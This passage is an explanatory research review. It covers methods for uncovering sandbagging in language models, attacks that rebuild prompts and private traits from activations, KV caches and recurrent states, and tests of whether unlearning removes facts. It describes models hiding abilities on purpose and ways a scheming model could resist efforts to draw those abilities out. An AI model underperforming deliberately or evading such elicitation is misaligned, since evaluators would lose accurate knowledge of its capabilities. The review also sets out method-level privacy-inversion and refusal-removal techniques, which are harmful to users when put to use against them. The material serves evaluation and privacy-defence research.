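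Editing a single layer can fail if the edit comes too early, because later layers write the signal again, or too late, because the answer is already in the rest of the activation, which the edit doesn't change. In one Llama model, layer 15 wrote the signal most strongly, and the model settled on an answer at about layer 22. Editing any single layer from 11 to 19 worked. In one Qwen model, the signal was still being written at layer 26, after the model had started to settle on an answer at about layer 24. The best single-layer edit recovered only 44%, but editing all the layers tested recovered 95%.

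The evidence for the start of the window is better than the evidence for its end. The layer with the strongest writing correlated at 0.84 with the best layer to edit across the 33 runs. To estimate where a model's answer becomes fixed, the researchers looked for the layer at which prompts that lead to the same letter suddenly become more alike. But in 13 of the 28 successful runs, the edit worked at layers beyond that point. Three fine-tuned Mistral models could be unlocked only at layers 27 to 30, although the estimate was that their answers were fixed by layer 16 or 19. Either the estimate is poor, or the answer can still change in these models much later than the account allows.

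An evaluator would also need examples of the model answering honestly. For a password-locked model, these came from prompts with the password, and an evaluator who has the password can use it instead of the edit. The edit is more practical for a model that sandbags only when it is told it's being evaluated, because the evaluator can get honest examples from ordinary prompts. The experiments scored only which letter the model chose, so they don't show that the same edit would keep a model working honestly while it writes a long program or attempts a hacking challenge.

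### Circuit-broken models and cached context

On circuit-broken models, the edit failed at every layer, with a median recovery of 2%. Tan and colleagues report that ordinary activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, also largely failed on circuit-broken models built earlier by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). Tan and colleagues' explanation is that every layer in the middle of a circuit-broken model changes the whole activation at once, so there is no single signal to correct and no layer where a correction could come in time.

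Supplying the password through the model's attention cache did work. A transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it processes, and reuses them when processing later tokens. The researchers ran a model on the password, saved the keys and values, and inserted them at every layer while the model processed a question without the password. This restored full accuracy in both the fine-tuned and the circuit-broken models.

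The result is true by construction because, as the paper proves, the model then computes exactly what it would have computed with the password in the prompt. The result confirms that circuit breaking left the ability intact, but typing the password would have confirmed that too.

More surprisingly, the exact password hardly mattered. The real one was a word and four digits between vertical bars. Context saved from a version of the password with the wrong digits worked about as well, and so did context from a different word and number in the same format. Without the bars, recovery fell to 60–70%. Training had apparently taught the models to respond to anything that looked like the password. By the same proof, typing these strings into the prompt would have had the same effect, so an evaluator who guessed the format could have unlocked the models with black-box access.

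### Noise and attention heads

In noise injection, an evaluator adds small random numbers to all of a model's weights and tests it again. This requires neither a password nor an honest reference state. If sandbagging is more fragile than the ability it hides, a little noise may disrupt the sandbagging first. Random numbers can't give a model scientific knowledge, so a clear rise in its score is good evidence that something was holding the score down.

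*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with several other methods, including a new one that targets attention heads, the thousands of units that carry out attention in a large model. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 questions, linked the heads whose outputs varied together most closely, and sorted the heads into groups. When they told a model to sandbag, heads had fewer links within their own groups. The drop was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but it appeared in all four models tested and was larger than the effect of rewording the honest prompt.

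They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, but only at the last token of the prompt. In a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, this raised accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of random heads gave 22%. In a further version of the method, they start with each selected head switched off and use a few correct answers to train a small adjustment to it.

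The next table gives accuracy for two models instructed to sandbag and two versions of Mistral that Hofstätter and colleagues trained to sandbag. In the first two columns, the training-based methods used four correct answers.

| Method | Mistral, told to sandbag | Qwen3-32B, told to sandbag | Mistral, password-locked | Mistral, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 27% | – | – |
| Beginning the model's reply for it | 31% | 68% | 50% | 25% |
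| Five correct examples in the prompt | 16% | 73% | 51% | 28% |
| Noise in the weights | 33% | 56% | 16% | 0% |
| Selected heads switched off | 53% | 65% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 65% | 57% | 21% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 68% | 64% | 18% | 29% |
| Selected heads switched off, then trained | 71% | 70% | 52% | 39% |

Noise was unreliable. It raised Qwen's score by 29 points but slightly lowered the score of another model that had been told to sandbag. The trained sandbaggers still scored below 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. An evaluator who sees no improvement under noise therefore can't conclude that a model is honest.

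The head-based method gave the best or nearly the best result in each column. However, two black-box methods did about as well on the password-locked model, and one of them beat every other method on Qwen. The head-based method also depends partly on black-box prompting. To avoid using the password, Niyigaba and colleagues began the locked model's reply for it and treated the result as the honest reference state. If a model completely resisted that kind of prompt, the method would have little usable reference for its comparison. The method was still useful when the prompt worked poorly, but its 39% on the circuit-broken model was well below its results on models that were only instructed to sandbag.

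### Training the model to do its best

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made locked models imitate a much weaker model and then tried to unlock them by fine-tuning on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Each answer is a single letter, which contains very little information, and a model can memorise a handful of letters without changing how it approaches the questions.

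Weak demonstrations often recover only part of a hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their true level, however many examples they saw. The demonstrations also need to come from tasks on which the model is hiding its ability. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject outside the lock had little effect. Taylor and colleagues found the same in the auditing game, where training a sandbagger on demonstrations from tests on which it was already doing its best did not restore its performance on the others.

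Even when nobody can write correct answers, an evaluator may be able to recognise them and so use reinforcement learning. This has the model attempt many problems and trains it towards the attempts that succeed. In the 2024 experiments, it recovered most of the ability to write code and to explain mistakes in code. It worked less well for maths when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, because there were few successes to reward.

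A model that sandbags deliberately could keep reinforcement learning from recovering some of its hidden abilities. In a post about the same experiments, Roger and Greenblatt describe a model that never tries a solution it is confident no human demonstration would contain, so reinforcement learning has no such attempt to reward. The risk is greatest for abilities beyond those of human experts, for which nobody can supply good demonstrations.

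Combining the two kinds of training may help, because imperfect demonstrations can force a model to make a serious attempt, which reinforcement learning can then improve. In the 2024 experiments, the combination often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. Ryd and colleagues (2026), whose work Tan and colleagues cite, apply the same sequence to removing sandbagging. This method requires being able to train the model and reliably grade its attempts, but it doesn't require a password or expert answers.

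### From model organisms to real models

Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock because they were trained on good answers to the tasks they later fail. A model that began sandbagging on its own might never have had such training. In a small test with models trained from scratch, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. That is still not much data, but the task was only to apply simple functions to four digits.

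Single-layer edits may depend even more on how the sandbagging arose. Roger and Greenblatt want password-locked models whose activations with and without the password don't form two very different clusters, which suggests that current models' activations do. Such clusters are ideal for an edit based on the difference between their averages. A model that weighs each question and fails only those that seem dangerous may have no single signal that a fixed edit could correct. The models that were only instructed to sandbag are perhaps the closest to this, since nobody trained a switch into them. All three passed on the first set of questions. Only one passed on the second, and another narrowly missed the threshold. An edit at a different layer would have worked in the two that failed.

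Roger and Greenblatt note that a real sandbagging model could also influence how it generalises from the training meant to unlock it, for example by doing well on the exact tasks in the demonstrations and staying weak on others. A developer that wanted to deceive auditors could make its model resist fine-tuning.

More capable models may, however, be easier to unlock, because they usually learn from fewer examples. Roger and Greenblatt expect about 100 ideal demonstrations to close 95% of the gap on narrow types of task, even for a scheming model. They are less confident about reinforcement learning, where they think their results could be considerably too optimistic. None of these expectations has been properly tested, because all the experiments used models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform.

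### Recovered or newly taught?

When a model improves after an intervention, the evaluator has to decide whether the model already had the ability. This is fairly easy when the intervention is an edit or added noise. An edit that sets one number to the same value for every question can't contain the answers to 100 different questions, so those answers must come from the model. Evaluators can also try random edits of the same size to check whether any disturbance that large would have produced the improvement.

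Fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because teaching is what it normally does. Even a single demonstration can show a model which format the test expects, and harmless models in the auditing game sometimes improved too. Several observations can help to separate the two explanations:

- **A matched honest model gains much less.** Suppose the same training raises a suspect model from 30% to 85% and a comparable honest model from 30% to 42%. About 12 points could then be due to the training itself, and the other 43 suggest a hidden ability. The difficulty is finding an honest model that is similar enough.
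- **The gain spreads to subjects that the demonstrations don't cover.** Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both code and maths, and training on either also recovered the other. Examples of code are unlikely to teach a model much maths. If the gain doesn't spread, though, the model may be sandbagging selectively.
- **The model outperforms its demonstrations.** The models that learned from Llama-7B did better than Llama-7B, so they can't have been only copying its answers.

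In an extreme case of the third kind, also from the 2024 experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more of the weak model's poor answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers are very unlikely to have taught the models to do better, so the training must have weakened the lock by accident. This result is good evidence of a hidden ability, but it also suggests that these locks are fragile and therefore an easy test for any method of undoing sandbagging.

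Whether the short training uncovered the ability or taught it is crucial for deciding whether a model, or its developer, was concealing something. It matters less for deciding whether to release the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the same training and end up with the ability either way.

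## What private information do activations give away?

Text inversion, the recovery of a prompt's words from activations, is enough for someone spying on users, though it is a nuisance for an auditor who wants to know what the model worked out. Activations can also reveal things the user never wrote, such as the model's guess at their age.

### Who holds other people's activations?

A company that runs a model for customers computes activations for every prompt. It normally sees the text too, so it has little reason to decode them. The risk is greater when someone receives activations without the text, often in a system meant to keep the text private. This can happen in several ways:

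- In split inference, the user's own device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest.
- In collaborative inference, several parties each run some layers of a model that is too large for one machine. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, which needs six machines with 24 GB graphics cards.
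- A service keeps the keys and values that attention reuses, known as the KV cache. It can take up many gigabytes, and services may move it to shared storage.
- A safety auditor or a research service may receive activations in order to study a model or screen it for errors.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also point to search systems that store activations of sensitive documents for later use. They note that people typically treat these activations as a privacy boundary because they assume nobody can turn them back into words.

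### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at their last token in an ordinary transformer. For any two prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for all possible weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume, much as a curve has zero area. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. A model that starts with random weights therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation, and the paper proves that ordinary training doesn't change this.

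A developer could still create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't rule out activations that are too similar to tell apart in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such cases in several models by comparing about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts. The closest pairs were still easy to distinguish, and rounding the weights to four bits didn't bring them closer together.

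Finding the prompt is feasible because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "my", "chest" and "hurts", and the first activation is $(2,1)$. Someone with the model's weights runs it on each word and gets $(2,1)$, $(0,3)$ and $(5,2)$, so the prompt begins with "my". They then try "my my", "my chest" and "my hurts" and compare the results with the second activation. For a prompt of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of checks is at most

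$$10 \times 50{,}000 = 500{,}000, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad 50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

possible sequences if they had to guess the whole prompt at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues built a search method on this idea, called SIPIT, which uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token prompt from four-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

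This approach requires the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. In principle the last activation alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery method to future work. Recovering 10 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B took about 550 seconds, and at that rate a 1,000-token prompt would take around 15 hours on one graphics card.

Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they let it run longer and check more candidates. SIPIT was faster and made no errors on the prompts they used to compare the two. Most of their method's errors were in common function words, and it recovered the words that carry content almost perfectly. A reconstruction with several errors could therefore still reveal a diagnosis or a name.

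The attacker can also tell when a reconstruction is wrong, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the observed activation. In these tests, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for reconstructions with an error than for correct ones. Someone trying to recover a refused answer usually can't check the result this way.

### Does a deeper layer hide the prompt?

Designers of split inference sometimes hope that running more layers on the user's device will protect the text, and some evidence supports this. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a simple attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the device ran two layers, 44% when it ran four and 35% when it ran eight. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports the same trend for GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, with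 the highest privacy score at the deepest cut.

Both studies used an attacker that trains a small network to guess tokens from activations. Unlike SIPIT, it doesn't check its guesses by running the language model on them. SIPIT's search took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first, and Słowikowski and Majewski recovered nearly all their prompts from GPT-2's last layer. The last layer still held the information, so the low recovery rates were due more to the simple attackers' limits than to any protection from depth.

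Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a method for recovering a prompt from its activations. The method adjusts stand-in embeddings for the whole prompt at once until they produce the observed activations, then looks up the nearest tokens. The table shows the results on 479 short prompts to a 32-layer Llama-2 model. The token score, F1, combines the share of original tokens that the method recovered with the share of its tokens that were correct. The layer 2 result comes from one variant of the method, and the results for deeper layers come from another.

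| Layer | Token score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 83% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 32% |
| 24 | 75% | 27% |
| 32 | 56% | 4% |

Exact recovery was much rarer from deeper layers, but a reader could still learn a lot from a partly correct text. Dong and colleagues highlight a 4,112-token medical consultation that they recovered from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token score of 87%. They recovered none of their long prompts exactly, because some stray tokens always remained.

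Withholding a model's weights makes it harder to reconstruct text from activations but doesn't prevent it. An auditor who sees only the activations can send the model their own prompts, record the resulting activations, and train a second model to translate activations into text. This method scored about 82% on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, and it works best when the auditor's prompts resemble the users'.

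Adding more participants to collaborative inference may not help much either. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* notes that the last of five participants already has to work back through 80% of the layers to recover the prompt, and predicts that having ten would make little difference. All its experiments were simulations.

### What does a stored KV cache reveal?

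*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies a service that runs a model inside protected hardware, which even the operator can't inspect. The KV cache is often too large to keep there, so the service stores it in ordinary memory for speed. The adversary is the operator, who has the cache and the model's weights but can't see the activations while the model runs.

They tried three ways of recovering prompts, using 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. The first is algebra. Leaving out an adjustment for the token's position, attention computes a key $k$ by multiplying its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and anyone who knows $W$ may be able to undo this:

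$$k = xW \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = kW^{-1}$$

If $x$ were a single number and $W$ were 2, a key of 6 would mean that $x$ was 3. In the first layer, $x$ is the embedding of one token, so recovering $x$ identifies the token. In later layers, $x$ also contains information from the context, and the method returned nonsense. The method also failed on most newer models, where $W$ turns $x$ into a shorter list of numbers and so has no inverse.

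The second method guesses each token, computes the keys or values it would produce, and compares them with the cache. It tries the most likely next tokens first and stops at the first unusually close match. One wrong match spoils the comparison for every later token, so the results depend on how close a match must be to be accepted. Luo and colleagues improved the results considerably by setting this threshold using prompts they already knew.

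The third method loads the cache into the model and gets the model to repeat what came before. The table shows how similar in meaning the recovered text is to the original. Identical texts score 1, and a random string scores below about 0.1.

| Model that produced the cache | Weights the adversary had | Algebra, first layer | Guessing with known prompts: first, middle, last layer | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
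| LLaMA-7B | The same | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.07 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | The original LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.89, 0.26, 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.07 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.09 |

With the right weights, guessing recovered almost everything from the cache of any single layer. For a 1-billion-parameter model, reconstruction took about 5 seconds per layer, or 2 seconds when the search ignored the least likely seven-eighths of the vocabulary.

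Results were uneven when only the weights from before fine-tuning were available. In the middle layer, the adjusted threshold even lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.26. Weights from a separately trained model were useless, so an outsider who obtains a cache needs to know which model family it came from.

### Models that compress the conversation

A KV cache grows with every token. To limit this growth, some newer models, including Qwen3.5, use a recurrent state in some of their layers. This state is a block of numbers that changes with each token but stays the same size, so it has no separate entry for each token that an adversary could match. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether private information survives being compressed into this state.

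Their adversary knows the model and can run it on invented histories to train simple classifiers. The adversary then sees a small part of the state for a new person. For Qwen3.5-2B, that part was 8,192 of 4.7 million numbers (0.17%), and the researchers reduced each one to a whole number from 0 to 8. Each history contained two private facts and three rules for how the assistant should respond to certain commands. Each fact and rule had four possible values. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in two runs, each with 128 new people.

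| What the classifiers had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First fact, a "condition" | 84% and 89% | 25% |
| Second fact, a "vault word" | 43% and 34% | 25% |
| Each response rule | 35–50% | 25% |
| Both facts | 37% and 30% | 6% |
| All three rules | 8% and 10% | 1.6% |

Only the first fact could be recovered reliably, and a word that could be anything would be much harder to find than one of four known options. The people and their histories were also synthetic. The results show that the state retains private information, but not that anyone could rebuild a conversation from it.

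Some of the information remained after the conversation moved on. The researchers trained classifiers on the state at the start and applied them unchanged after 24 turns about public subjects. The classifiers still identified the first fact 42% of the time, compared with 21% in matched conversations that had a different fact. So deleting a fact from the visible prompt may not remove it from a state the service continues to use.

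Fu and colleagues also recovered information from power use, without reading the state. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it processes. They measured the power a test circuit used while it performed part of the model's computation. The measurements let them identify the first fact for 51 of 64 new people and the vault word for 49.

On a shared Nvidia A100, an ordinary account could see the power use of the whole device. The researchers sent repeated requests and used the power readings to estimate the age of the person whose history the model held. The estimates were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the typical age. The error rose to 9.6 years in a more realistic test where the service kept its usual caches. The first test took more than five minutes of measurement per person, plus separate calibration.

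### Traits the user never mentioned

Classifiers can estimate a writer's age from a model's activations even when the writer doesn't state it. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B comments by 300 synthetic authors and trained classifiers on its recurrent state. For authors the classifiers hadn't seen, the average error in age was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years from guessing the typical age for everyone. The classifiers also predicted sex, relationship status and level of education better than guesses based on how common each category was.

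Natural language autoencoders can reveal such traits without a separate classifier for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders' descriptions mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker from early in the message, before it mentioned vodka. The researchers found the same pattern in four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

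These were guesses from weak or misleading cues. The researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Such a readout shows what the model assumes about a user, which can be wrong. An observer can check a rebuilt prompt by running the model on it, but can't check whether the user is Russian that way.

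An observer who has only activations may not need such a readout, since they could in some cases reconstruct the text and then ask a language model about its author. The descriptions sometimes include sentences quoted from the input, but they are too short to reproduce a long prompt in full.

### Personal details from training data

A model may also have memorised personal details from its training data, such as the email address of someone who has never used the model. These details are stored in the weights, so they don't depend on what the current user types. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations that affect how often a model writes such details.

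Researchers found activation directions in three open models that affect how much training data the model leaks across many prompts. Adding one usually made the model reveal more details from its training data, though not in every combination of model, dataset and prompting method. Removing one reduced the number of leaked records by up to 3,562 and left the quality of the text largely unchanged. Developers could remove these directions to reduce leakage, but anyone who downloads the model can skip that step.

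### What do the defences cost?

Adding noise to the cache takes little compute but protects privacy poorly. Luo and colleagues used differential privacy, in which a smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger privacy. Values of 1 to 10 are typical for strong protection, but at those values the models could no longer answer questions. The main comparison therefore used $\varepsilon = 10^8$, which guarantees almost no privacy.

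Their own defence, KV-Cloak, disguises the cache in a way that the service can reverse. It treats the keys or values for a block of 16 or more tokens as a matrix $K$ and stores

$$K' = S\,P\,(K + A)\,M$$

where $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices, $A$ is a secret mask and $P$ puts the tokens in a new random order each time. Without the shuffling, an adversary who could submit their own prompts could compare the results and solve for $S$ and $M$. The shuffling doesn't affect the model's answers, because each key already contains its token's position.

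The table compares the defences. The similarity and reading scores are for LLaMA-3.2-1B, with the adversary using the guessing method and known prompts. The times are for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which takes about 3,440 milliseconds to compute each gigabyte of cache in the first place.

| Defence | Similarity of recovered text | Reading-comprehension score | Added time per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 46% | – |
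| Noise, $\varepsilon = 10^8$ | 0.97–1.00 | 26% | 5 ms |
| KV-Cloak | 0.05 | 46% | 15 ms |
| AES encryption | Not tested | Not tested | 3,021 ms |

Noise at this level made the model much worse and barely affected the reconstruction. KV-Cloak stopped all three attacks with very little effect on the model's performance, but Luo and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence. By their formula, a brute-force search for the secret matrices would take on the order of $10^{19}$ operations with 16-token blocks. That is a lot of work for one conversation, but far less than the roughly $10^{38}$ operations that modern encryption is designed to require. Blocks of 64 tokens would raise the figure above $10^{90}$. KV-Cloak also needs secure storage for its keys, and the current version doesn't support models that use whole-number arithmetic to save memory.

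The encryption figure probably overstates how slow AES is, because the benchmark used unoptimised code. Many processors have built-in AES instructions that can encrypt a gigabyte in well under a second. AES has also had decades of public scrutiny, so a service with moderate traffic might reasonably prefer it even if it is slower. The service would still have to decrypt the cache before using it, so encryption protects the stored data but not the running computation.

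Confidential computing protects a computation by running it in hardware that the operator can't inspect. It doesn't protect a cache that the service moves outside that hardware, which is the weakness Luo and colleagues exploited. Their benchmark doesn't include the overhead of keeping the whole cache inside. Confidential computing also leaves power readings exposed, and Fu and colleagues note that Nvidia has recommended turning them off in these deployments.

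Dong and colleagues tested several defenses for split inference, including rounding, randomly dropping values and two kinds of noise. None stopped the attack that works without the weights unless it also badly damaged the model's answers. A more targeted approach is to train small added components that hide sensitive words more than common ones. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that this reduced the recovery of sensitive tokens by up to 35 percentage points relative to common tokens. Prioritizing sensitive words makes sense because Słowikowski and Majewski found that words that carry content were the easiest to recover, but the gain is relative and doesn't make the remaining text safe.

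Compression alone has protected activations no better than depth has. Four-bit weights didn't stop SIPIT, shorter keys stopped only the algebraic attack on the cache, and a fixed-size recurrent state still leaked private facts. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing or transmitting activations is in effect handling the user's text, and should carry the same legal duties to protect and delete it. Fu and colleagues recommend the same access controls for recurrent states as for prompts, and clearing or recomputing the state between sessions. Even strict control of activations wouldn't keep a prompt completely private, because Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues inferred short secret numbers from models' ordinary replies alone (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026).

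## What does access to the weights change?

Someone with a model's weights can run any activation readout on any prompt. They can also retrain the model, which is usually an easier way to get an answer it refuses to give. The table compares five parties who might want information that a model doesn't state. An API customer sends prompts from their own software, not through a chat window.

| Party | What they can see or change | Readouts they could run | Other ways to get the information |
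|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | The model's replies | None | Rewording the question or asking it many times |
| API customer | Replies; on some services, token probabilities and limited fine-tuning | None that need activations, but they may be able to compare the probabilities of candidate answers | Beginning the model's reply for it, or fine-tuning, where the service allows it |
| Outside auditor | Usually only replies; sometimes a version without refusal training, or some activations | Usually none; probes if the developer supplies activations, and others if the developer runs them | Asking the version without refusal training |
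| Company hosting an open-weight model | Everything, including customers' prompts | All of them | Reading the prompts as text |
| Downloader | Everything, but only for their own prompts | All of them | Fine-tuning the model or removing its refusals |

An API customer can sometimes change a model without receiving its weights. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service.

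### What a readout adds to fine-tuning

A readout adds risk only if it gives someone more than they could get in other ways with the same access. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal direction, and the model will then usually answer refused requests in full and respond to follow-up questions. The activation oracle tested on refused requests did far worse, even at the best token positions. The two experiments used different models and requests, but a downloader still has little reason to choose the oracle. Fine-tuning is also a stronger method than a readout for recovering hidden abilities.

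Some open models refuse so little that there is hardly any need to recover refused answers from their activations. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

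Readouts matter more to someone who has a model's activations but not its weights, for instance from a service that stores activations, because that person can't retrain the model. Ready-made tools also reduce the effort. *Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* used an oracle that was already public, so its experiments required no training. Developers can also use readouts to check whether knowledge they tried to remove from a model is still there.

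### Does unlearning remove a fact?

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or hazardous biology. Ideally, the model would then be indistinguishable from one that never saw the material. Most methods train the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability while preserving its performance on other text. A method called RMU instead pushes the activations for the unwanted material in a random direction.

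Researchers have doubted for several years that unlearning removes much information from a model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, summarise an early result by Patil, Hase and Bansal, who used the logit lens to decode supposedly deleted facts from intermediate layers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught them the tested facts, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

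Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a fact can disappear from a model's output and remain in its activations. The output matrix $U$ turns the last activation $r$ into a score for each token. Suppose that moving along some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount $\lambda$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so for any number $c$

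$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U^{\top}(r + c\,v)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U^{\top}r + c\lambda\mathbf{1}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(U^{\top}r)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For example, let "2004" have the score $2r_1 + r_2$ and "2005" the score $r_1 + r_2$. If $r_1 = 1$, the model gives "2004" a probability of 73% whatever the value of $r_2$. If $r_2$ is 3 when the true answer is 2005 and 0 when it isn't, a probe can read the fact from $r_2$, but nobody can see it in the output.

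This proves that a model's activations can hold information missing from its output, but not that real unlearning methods leave models in that state. To test whether they do, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer of several unlearned models. They trained on 80% of the questions about the deleted material and tested on the other 20%. When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The new matrix at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005, for all three.

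The new matrices also recovered substantial hazardous biology knowledge from a model treated with RMU, although linear probes in earlier work had found little. But each matrix has many millions of weights and was trained on answers about the same subjects as the test, so some of the answers it recovered could be good guesses learned from that training. The main results don't include the same test on a model never trained on the material, which would show how much guessing contributes.

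Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained the models for 75 steps on a small part of the deleted news articles. The table gives scores out of 100 for reproducing the articles and for answering questions about them. Their own method, PARS, trains a model so that matrices like these fail.

| Unlearning method | Reproducing text, before retraining | Reproducing text, after | Answering questions, before retraining | Answering questions, after |
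|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The SimNPO model reproduced more text after retraining than the original model had before any unlearning, so retraining must have taught it something. Some of the other increases may also come from new learning, which is why Deeb and Roger's separation of training facts from test facts is valuable. The models also kept much of their ability to answer questions after unlearning. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage scores were 81–93, compared with 96 for the original model. A chat user who asked each question many times could see many of the right answers without any readout, but wouldn't know which were right.

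*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) helps to explain why facts persist in a model after it has been trained to forget them. It compared a model's activations before and after this training, called unlearning, and found that they stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. This suggests that unlearning mainly changed how the model turns a fact into an answer, although high overall similarity could hide a small change that matters for one fact.

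*TULIP* (2026) describes copying activations from a middle layer of a model that had learned a set of facts into a model that had not. The second model then produced the right token for every fact, so the copied activations must have contained the answers. The second model's later layers only had to put those answers into words, which any language model can do. *TULIP* concludes that unlearning should disrupt the earlier step, where the model forms the answer.

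### Measuring what remains

Lee and colleagues turned this kind of copying into a score for how thoroughly a model has forgotten. They need three models: one trained on everything, one trained without the unwanted facts, and the unlearned model. They copy activations at one layer from the model that never saw a fact into the model that knows it, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this fall $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$. They then do the same with activations from the unlearned model to get $\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}$. If unlearning worked at that layer, the two falls should be about equal. The score is a weighted average over the layers where the first fall is large enough to matter:

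$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}\, e_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}, \qquad e_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never}}} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose the falls at two layers are 2 and 1 for the model that never saw the fact, and 0.5 and 0.8 for the unlearned model. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, so the score is $(2 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.8)/3 \approx 0.43$. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's activations are no more useful than those of a model that never saw it.

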